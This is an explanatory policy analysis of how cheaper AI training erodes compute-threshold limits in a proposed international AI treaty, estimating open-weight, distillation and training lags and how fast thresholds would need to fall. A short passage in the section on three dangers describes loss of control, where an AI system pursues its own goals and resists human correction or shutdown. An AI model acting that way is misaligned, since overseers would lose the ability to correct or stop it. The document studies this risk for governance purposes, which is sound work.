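# Expanding an AI Coalition or Tightening Its Controls as Training Gets Cheaper

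## The decision a coalition faces when training gets cheaper

Several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree on common limits for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The states that agreed would be members of a coalition. Such proposals commonly limit the computation used to train a model, because officials can measure computation and find the machines that perform it. But developers keep learning to reach the same capability with less computation. A limit that kept a dangerous model out of reach when the members signed it may fail to do so a few years later, and the coalition then has to decide how to respond.

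No such coalition exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for one that the United States and China would lead. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training), approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered the training of some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

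Suppose the treaty enters into force and one state with a modest stock of AI chips stays outside. Two years later its engineers, who aren't bound by the treaty, can train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 with 8 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the original amount. The members also have a problem at home, because 8 × 10²² FLOP is below the threshold of their own ban, and a laboratory on their territory could now apply for permission to train such a model.

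The fiftyfold saving in this example is hypothetical, but it has a precedent. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the least computation that sufficed for a fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from about 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in roughly two years. The score was low (15% after a correction for guessing), and the computation needed for harder capabilities may not fall at the same pace. Still, the trend is clearly downward. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of three to sixty each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, the engineers in the example would need only a ninth of the original computation after two years.

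Scher and colleagues anticipated this, and their draft also restricts research into better training algorithms, but that restriction binds only members. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues past innovations, counts how many of them researchers could still have found under a given cap on computation, and concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

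### Why computing power is the usual point of control

During training, a model learns from data by adjusting billions of internal numbers called parameters or weights. Running the finished model is called inference. Barnett notes that a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run a copy afterwards. Preventing a capability from existing is therefore much easier at the training stage.

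FLOP measure the size of a training run, not its speed. A common rule of thumb, which Mertens and colleagues use, estimates FLOP as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text). A model with 70 billion parameters that reads two trillion tokens therefore takes 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a little under the level at which the draft treaty bans training. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, such as a reporting requirement, an approval requirement or a ban. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points to thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which has since been revoked.

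*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power with data, algorithms and talent as a target for regulation. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, and governments have a poor record of restricting their spread. The United States, for example, tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, owners can deny others access to them, and capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else. Large clusters are also hard, though not impossible, to hide because they draw tens of megawatts of power and fill buildings the size of several football fields.

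The concentrated supply chain helps too. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Ownership is less concentrated, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that five American technology companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

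All of these advantages apply only to large training runs. A coalition that monitors big data centers sees very little of what happens on a few dozen chips, and as training gets cheaper, developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability.

### The access effect and the performance effect

It would be natural to conclude that cheaper training simply erodes the position of whoever is ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2025, argue that this is only half of what happens. Their model has two steps. Money buys computation at a rate that depends on the price and quality of chips, and computation yields performance at a rate that depends on algorithms. If i is the investment, f_h the conversion by hardware and f_a the conversion by algorithms, then performance is

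p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both conversions improve over time, so the whole curve of performance against investment shifts. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more actors can afford it. There is also a performance effect, because the same investment buys better performance for everyone, including the largest spenders.

Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, so a treaty's compute threshold becomes less effective at limiting that capability. Cheaper chips don't change what a training run at the threshold can achieve, but they let more non-members afford a run of that size.

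Some invented figures show how the effects play out over time. Suppose a dangerous capability X costs $10 billion to train, costs fall tenfold in each period, and three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million respectively on a training run. The first developer reaches X after one period, when it costs $1 billion, the second after two periods and the third after three. But if a more dangerous capability Y costs ten times as much as X, the first developer reaches Y in the same period that the second reaches X. Heim and Pilz describe the same pattern without numbers in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, where the leader has already reached Y by the time the follower reaches X.

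If budgets stay constant and everyone shares the same improvements, the delay between two developers follows directly:

delay = ln(ratio of their budgets) ÷ ln(factor by which costs fall per period).

The capability lag, which is what matters to a coalition, is the time between the first model with a given capability and the moment actors outside the coalition's control have the same capability. It does not depend on how difficult the capability is. In the example, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget trails by two periods for both X and Y. If costs fell a hundredfold per period, it would trail by one. Faster progress shortens the time between developers reaching a capability without changing the order in which they reach it.

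Decent evidence supports the part of the model in which large spenders reach new capabilities first. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of training computation, and find that algorithms and company know-how matter far more for small, efficient models. A recent dangerous case also fits. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic, a leading American developer, describing its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026 as a leap in the ability to find software vulnerabilities and work out ways to exploit them. On the access side, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 with its V3 model while reporting only $5.6 million for the final training run. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* treats this as roughly in line with the existing trend.

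Pilz and colleagues discuss several things that the simple version leaves out. Leaders have raised their budgets much faster than others and keep some of their best methods secret, which lengthens the lag. The lag for a particular model ends at once if its developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. A few dangerous capabilities may never need a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 used, and similar tools could help design biological weapons.

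In the model, the leader stays ahead because it keeps spending its full budget on training. Coalition members who cap their training runs give up much of that advantage, while the access effect still helps everyone outside the coalition. Pilz and colleagues argue that the longer a pause among companies lasts, the more actors can build what the participants have agreed not to build.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

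Researchers disagree about how long large spenders keep a meaningful advantage. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that returns to additional computation diminish so strongly that developers with small budgets will end up close to the leaders. In a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, an overlapping team (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) narrows the claim. They prove that the gap closes in the long run on any performance measure with an upper limit. On measures without one, the gap generally persists unless performance grows extremely slowly with computation (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation).

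Their example is chess, where the value of more computation depends on the opponent. Engines can probably keep using it to improve against each other for a very long time, but it no longer matters against humans, since any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion.

The policy researcher Helen Toner draws a similar distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is the goal of tracking or restraining whichever models are the most advanced, and those will continue to need enormous clusters. A fixed-capability target is the goal of keeping one specific ability out of reach. Toner's example is a model that can help a novice hack the US power grid. The novice needs only a model that is good enough for the task, and the cost of one drops every year until the model fits on a gaming computer.

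Toner compares the falling cost of training with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Guarding enrichment plants would work at first. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land.

Coalition members who want to supervise only frontier models have to raise the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow, or they will also be supervising many unremarkable models. But if they want to keep the power-grid capability out of reach, they have to lower the threshold as training gets cheaper. A fixed threshold in a treaty therefore becomes less suited to either aim over time, and a coalition should know which aim it has before renegotiating the figure.

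The coalition can respond in four ways. Its members can lower the compute threshold so that training a model with the capability they fear remains prohibited. They can recruit more states, so that the prohibited training run is legal in fewer places. They can shift their controls from training compute to what a model can do, or to who may use, host or release it. Or they can accept that the capability will spread and use their lead to build defenses, during the period that Toner calls an adaptation buffer. A coalition may well combine these responses.

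### Three dangers

The choice among these responses depends on what the members fear, which public debate often leaves unclear. Toner reports that many people who call for keeping AI from spreading cite terrorism as the reason but, when questioned, turn out to be at least as worried about AI systems escaping human control. It is useful to distinguish three dangers.

Misuse by small groups is mostly a fixed-capability problem. The attackers are numerous, hard to deter and poor by the standards of AI companies, but they can wait for prices to fall. Toner accepts that a single attack with a new pathogen or on critical infrastructure could be catastrophic. A lead gives the coalition warning, because its members learn from their own models what attackers will be able to do later. Fogelson and colleagues point out, however, that some of the harm depends on quantities without an obvious ceiling,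 such as how many targets an attacker can hit at once or how quickly an attack adapts to active defenders. For those, a better model is still worth having.

The risk of a rival state overtaking the coalition is different because it depends on relative position. A non-member that reaches the members' level of two years ago has gained much only if the members have stood still since then. The potential rivals are few and rich, and they need large clusters, which satellites and customs officers have some chance of noticing. Toner considers export controls on chips useless for preventing anyone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many players can assemble a world-class cluster. This is also the danger that the coalition's own restraint can make worse.

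Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals of its own and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Scher and colleagues give this as the main reason for their treaty. A lead does not in itself protect the coalition, since the largest spender may well build the first uncontrollable system, and that spender may be a member. Nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins. Barnett would set the threshold low enough to include systems that can automate AI research, because these could produce dangerous successors, and doubts that states could ever prove to each other that they had deleted such a model. Cheaper training also allows the danger to come from outside the coalition. Pilz and colleagues observe that even if every leading developer recognises an uncontrollable design and leaves it alone, the ability to build it keeps spreading, which raises the chance that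 somebody eventually does. Toner does not expect adaptation to help much in this case, because societies have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than the people who made them.

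## Estimating how much time the lead gives

Non-members can get the capability by three routes, and the lead lasts only as long as the fastest route still open to them takes. Someone may publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A non-member may train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which costs far less than developing the capability from scratch. Or a non-member may train a comparable model independently. It helps to estimate the open-weight lag, the distillation lag and the training lag separately, because the evidence for each is different and a coalition can close some routes more easily than others.

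### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The open-weight lag is the easiest to measure, since release dates are public and anyone can test the models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models had taken to reach each score after the best models did. The lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. It varied a good deal over time, and in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

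In May 2026 Epoch AI used a somewhat different method and estimated an average lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. That test is generous to the open model, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

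A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap in that period was 8 ECI points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. By the same measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

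The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by 29 days, to 93, because the lag keeps growing until somebody releases a better open model. A coalition should use the lag at release to estimate when a particular capability will become freely available, and the 93-day figure to judge how good the free models are today.

These comparisons use only released models. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that the leading laboratories may have stronger private models. If so, the capability lag is longer than the measured lag by however long the leader held its model back.

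Small groups may also lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The range comes mostly from the choice of test. The lag was 6.3 months on a composite index, 7.4 months on a set of hard science questions, and 12.4 months on a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Developers of small models are more likely to optimise for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

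### Why the lag for a dangerous capability may differ

Optimising for benchmarks also affects the larger open-weight models. Epoch AI gives this as one reason the four-month figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks suggests the effect is large, with open models roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

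Some of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. People who run private tests on Chinese models often rent them from third-party hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and these hosts sometimes run the models with faults that lower the scores. Still, a coalition cares about what a model can do on unfamiliar tasks, and the private tests are probably the better guide to that.

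An average over many abilities can also hide a large gap in the one that matters. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% in a study of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

For cybersecurity, several groups have measured the lag directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program, and on simulated networks that a model must break into without help. One of the network tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2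 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On the corporate network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

Other estimates are close to the upper end of that range. Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind on 291 offensive cybersecurity tasks, as The Decoder reported. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity, reported by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, was six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Outside cybersecurity, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

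AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made in April 2026, but evidence that they could came within weeks. Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, announced GLM-5.3 in August. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's own experiment also found that the capability was real. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions that had not yet received them, for roughly $1,000 each.

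The case shows the risk of relying on an average. In late July, an adviser looking at Kimi K3's score could have thought that the coalition had plenty of time on cybersecurity, but a single release by another company changed that a few weeks later.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Extrapolating from past lags can give a misleading date for when open models will catch up. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index in June 2026 and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. But Dborin, who works for a company that serves AI models, also averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks and found it steady at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's measure of the lag on a related index was 93 days.

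Other series do point to a narrowing. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is down from the six to ten months it measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time. It finds that open models lag by about 4.4 months, and that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. However, Mozilla advocates for open models, and small errors in either doubling time would greatly change the 11-month estimate.

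By contrast, the average gap in Epoch AI's studies rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence that the gap is widening, since the two studies used different methods and the first one's interval runs to 5.3 months. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since then on both public and private tests. Raschka's lags at release show no clear direction: 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 175 for Ergo and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

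Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Every good model now scores near the top on benchmarks that were hard in 2023, so the gap seems to vanish. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore uses a separate set of benchmarks for each period's models. By that measure, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, and DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

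The evidence does not support planning on the lag either shrinking or growing. Three to seven months is a reasonable range for a capability that companies sell openly, or perhaps up to ten if the private benchmarks are right. Some releases will fall outside this range.

How well these figures apply to a coalition also depends on whether China is a member. The leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so the lag largely measures how long Chinese companies take to catch up with American ones. It applies almost directly to a coalition without China. If both countries were members, most of the companies that now close the gap would be subject to the coalition's rules, and the relevant lag would be that of slower developers elsewhere, which nobody has measured.

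### How fast the computation requirement falls

The training lag depends on how quickly the computation needed for a fixed capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls this catch-up progress, as distinct from the progress that pushes the frontier forward. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.)

Researchers mostly infer the rate from models that already exist. For each model, they need the amount of training computation, a benchmark score and the release date. The data are limited because companies often keep the computation secret and few benchmarks remain useful for long enough to show a trend.

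There are two common ways to estimate how fast the computation needed to reach a given performance is falling. The simpler one is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fit a line through them. The slope is the rate of improvement. The other is to assume an equation that relates computation, time and performance, and fit it to all the models at once. This uses more of the data, but the estimate depends on whether the equation is right.

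Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took the second approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or close to 3x a year. Their 90% interval was 2 to 22 months, or 64x to about 1.5x a year. The study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It predates the reasoning models, which gain much of their ability in later stages known as post-training, so the 3x figure is best read as a past rate.

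MIRI fitted lines to models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training, to estimate how fast the computation needed for each capability level fell. The rate differed by level, with a median of 16x a year. MIRI's headline estimate was an average of about 60x a year, weighted by judgement, which is equivalent to the required computation halving every two months. Its forecast for the following year was lower, at 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

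Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, returned to the question in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess for all stages of training together is 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. The published estimates Ho collected run from about 1.1x to 300x once their uncertainty is included.

Ho acknowledges weaknesses in both methods. Fitting a line to a few data points sometimes gives absurd results, such as 30,000x a year. One of Ho's statistical models assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is false, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, showed that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower. Training for the benchmarks makes progress look faster than it is. Most estimates also leave out much of post-training, which probably makes progress look slower than it is.

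Individual cases tend to give lower estimates. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a standard knowledge test. Ho estimates a gain of 2x to 5x a year from this comparison. Mertens and colleagues observed a fiftyfold fall over about two years in the computation needed to reach a low score, which works out to roughly 7x a year.

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The 3x figure describes text prediction before 2023, and the 60x figure describes recent benchmark scores after all stages of training. The recent figures are more relevant to a coalition, since outsiders would use post-training too. A coalition would be unwise to rely on a plan that only works at 3x.

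### Whether small developers get the full gain

A coalition could misjudge a small state even if it had the average rate right. At 10x a year, efficiency would have grown a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are, and discusses two explanations.

Better data is one reason training is getting cheaper. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and to examples that other models generate. These improvements should help small training runs as well as large ones, and the data can be copied.

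Some innovations also save more computation the larger the training run is, so their advantage can grow without any further invention. Ho describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000.

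If much of the measured progress depends on scale, a non-member gains less from it than the published estimates suggest, because the compute saving at its own scale is smaller than at the frontier. Some of the progress would also stop for a developer whose training runs could not grow, for instance because the coalition had cut off its supply of chips. A more careful calculation from the same experiments gives an improvement of only 2.23x a year at 10²³ FLOP.

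Ho does not regard the matter as settled. The experiments did not cover better data or post-training, and they stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Capabilities also improved over the year before Ho wrote even though training computation grew little, and better data explains this more easily. A coalition should not count on scale dependence to slow its rivals.

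The "meek models" argument of Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson pulls the other way, towards convergence. A simplified version starts from the scaling laws that researchers fit to language models, in which the prediction error L falls towards a floor E:

L = E + A·x^(−α).

Here x is effective computation, meaning the computation used multiplied by the efficiency gained so far, and A and α are constants. Suppose a large and a small developer both keep their budgets fixed, while better methods multiply each one's effective computation by g every year. The difference between their errors then shrinks by a factor of g^α a year. If g = 10 and α = 0.15, a value chosen for illustration, the difference falls by about 30% a year.

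The small developer still reaches each capability as many months after the leader as before, but their models become more alike, so the lead is worth less. The ECI does not show this convergence, since the average gap was 7 points in the October 2025 study and 8 in the May 2026 study. That does not refute the argument, because the proof by Fogelson and colleagues covers only measures with an upper limit, and the ECI has none.

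### Calculating the training lag

Suppose a capability first needs C FLOP, and a non-member can muster K FLOP for a training run. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the requirement after t years is C/gᵗ. The non-member can train the model once this has fallen to K, so the training lag in years is

T = ln(C/K) ÷ ln(g).

For example, C could be 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about what Epoch AI speculatively estimates for xAI's Grok 4, and K could be 10²⁴, the level at which the draft treaty bans training. Reaching K would take 300 Nvidia H100 chips a little over three months, since each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. The non-member has to make up a factor of 500, which takes 5.7 years at 3x a year, 2.7 years at 10x and 1.5 years at 60x.

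K is unlikely to stand still. If it grows by a factor of k each year, the non-member closes the gap from both sides:

T = ln(C/K) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(k)),

where K is now the computation available at the start. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the AI computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. A non-member that kept pace with this would have k = 2.5.

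| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Years if K stays at 10²⁴ | Years if K grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 9.0 | 3.9 |
| 3x | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 10x | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 20x | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 60x | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The difference between the two columns is the time the coalition would gain by keeping the non-member's computing power constant. It gains more than two and a half years at 3x a year, about nine months at 10x, and between three and four months at 60x. Controls on chips therefore add the most time at the slowest rate, when the coalition needs it least.

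A particular state might not manage 2.5x a year. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. But a state that starts with almost nothing can increase its computing power much faster than the average for a while, if someone sells it the chips.

Uncertainty about g affects T more than uncertainty about C or K does. A tenfold error in either C or K changes T by one year if g is 10, and by about two years if g is 3. With K constant, T falls from nine years to 1.6 as g rises across Ho's range from 2x to 50x.

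The formula would have overestimated the lead in one recent case. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Less than seven months later, in January 2026, Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher on the ECI and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 1/86 as much as Grok 4. For a compute gap of that size, the formula gives a lead of 4.1 years at 3x a year, 1.9 years at 10x and 1.1 years at 60x.

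The main reason is probably that Grok 4 used far more computation than its level of capability required. In the same month Alibaba released an open-weight model that scored within two points of it and took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a hundredth as much. So C should be the least computation with which anyone could have reached the capability at the time, which is often much less than the first model used. An adviser who sets C to the size of the first training run will get a lag that is too long. Since nobody knows the minimum for a new capability, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with C ten and a hundred times lower. At g = 10, with K constant, these corrections shorten the lag from 2.7 years to 1.7 years and about eight months, respectively.

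### Shortcuts that make the lag shorter

The formula assumes that the non-member trains its model from scratch, without help from stronger ones. Distillation makes that assumption false. No one seems to have measured the distillation lag, but there is some evidence on how much computation distillation saves. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took only 3% of the computation to train.

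If a non-member could save as much on the model in the example, C would fall from 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With K constant, T would then be 2.5 years at 3x, 1.2 years at 10x and eight months at 60x. These figures are only illustrative, because DistilBERT was a small model from before chatbots and the same ratio may not hold for frontier models. The saving may also be counted twice, since some estimates of g come from data that include distilled models.

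Distillation itself can be quick for a developer with full access to the stronger model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and, in the same week, a version distilled into a much smaller model from Alibaba. In Epoch AI's data, the small model matched OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, on hard science questions. The small model fits on a gaming graphics card.

An outsider needs access to a stronger model's outputs to distill it. If companies sell the model to the public, a skilled developer's distillation lag is unlikely to be much longer than the open-weight lag. Developers of open-weight models can already use distillation, so their measured lag of three to seven months reflects any time it saves them. If the members keep a model to themselves, the distillation lag doesn't begin until someone obtains its outputs.

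Another shortcut is to improve an existing open-weight model. Z.ai did this with its own model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as attributing every gain in GLM-5.3 to post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Anyone who downloads a strong base model can try the same and pay only for the later stages. There is no public figure for how much computation those stages took for GLM-5.3, so an adviser can't quantify the saving. But the case involved one of the capabilities that a coalition would worry about most, and an estimate that assumed training from scratch would not have accounted for it.

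A coalition that leaves publication and access unrestricted should therefore plan on a lead of months, whatever the formula gives. If its members stopped publishing weights and kept outsiders from using their strongest models, the training lag would apply, and the lead might last a year or more. But weights already published would stay public, and non-members would start from the best of them.

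## Lowering the compute threshold

The most direct response to cheaper training is to lower the treaty's compute threshold. This prohibits laboratories in member countries from training, on a modest budget, the models that the members formed the coalition to prevent. It also matters to members that distrust each other, because each will want to know that the others cannot reach a banned capability with a permitted training run. A lower threshold has no effect on non-members, who never accepted the old one.

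### The limits in the draft treaty

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, developers need approval for any training run between 10²² FLOP and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. To get approval, a developer gives a joint technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then agree in writing. The developer may use only training techniques from an approved list.

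A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and the developers of many of them had published the weights. No treaty can recall those copies, so the draft lets people keep using them and forbids only large modifications. The limit is fairly generous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at about 1% of the original training computation in the usual case, and 1% of 10²⁵ FLOP is exactly 10²³. Ordinary fine-tuning would therefore remain legal even for a model ten times above the ban. (Their figure predates most reasoning models, which need a good deal more post-training.)

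The draft also requires members, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and open it to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

The cluster limit is meant to make a banned training run impractically slow on unregistered hardware. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. At half that speed, 16 chips would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. In 16-bit arithmetic, at 40% of the maximum speed, the same run would take about five years.

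### Why the limits are below existing models

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses a quarter of the compute that DeepSeek-R1 took and costs around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* accepts that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the sense that matters to the treaty, but still recommends a ban that starts well below the compute used to train them.

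The main reason for lowering the threshold is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs. Developers can forecast how accurately a larger model will predict text, but that accuracy does not reliably show which specific abilities the model will have, and the forecast holds only while algorithms and data stay the same. Frontier models also seemed close to some dangerous abilities. Several companies had said that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

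The other reason is delay. MIRI expected a treaty to take effect one or two years after the November 2025 draft, and by then a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, such a run would match a 2025 run of 10²⁵ FLOP by late 2026 and one of 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2027. A ban that took effect in late 2027 would then permit models not far short of the 2025 frontier. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the equivalent in late 2027 is only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Negotiators who copied the figure from the draft without adjusting it could therefore sign a much weaker treaty than MIRI intended.

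Arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. But a navy can verify that a ship is gone, whereas published model weights stay in circulation.

### How fast the limit has to fall

Suppose the members want to keep the limit at the same level of capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the limit after t years has to be

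L = 10²⁴ ÷ gᵗ,

and 16 H100s reach it in 730 ÷ gᵗ days.

| Years since the start | Limit at 3x a year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Limit at 10x a year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 730 days | 10²⁴ | 730 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 243 days | 10²³ | 73 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 10²² | 7 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 10²¹ | 18 hours |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 10²⁰ | under 2 hours |

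If efficiency improves tenfold a year, then after one year an unregistered cluster can reach the new limit in 73 days. The ban still applies to the cluster's owner, but the cluster rule now does little to enforce it. To make the run take two years again, the members would have to register every cluster above 1.6 H100s, or above about five if efficiency improves threefold a year. Scher and colleagues foresee lowering the registration threshold to eight chips. That would double the running time, which would offset less than four months of progress at 10x a year and between seven and eight months at 3x.

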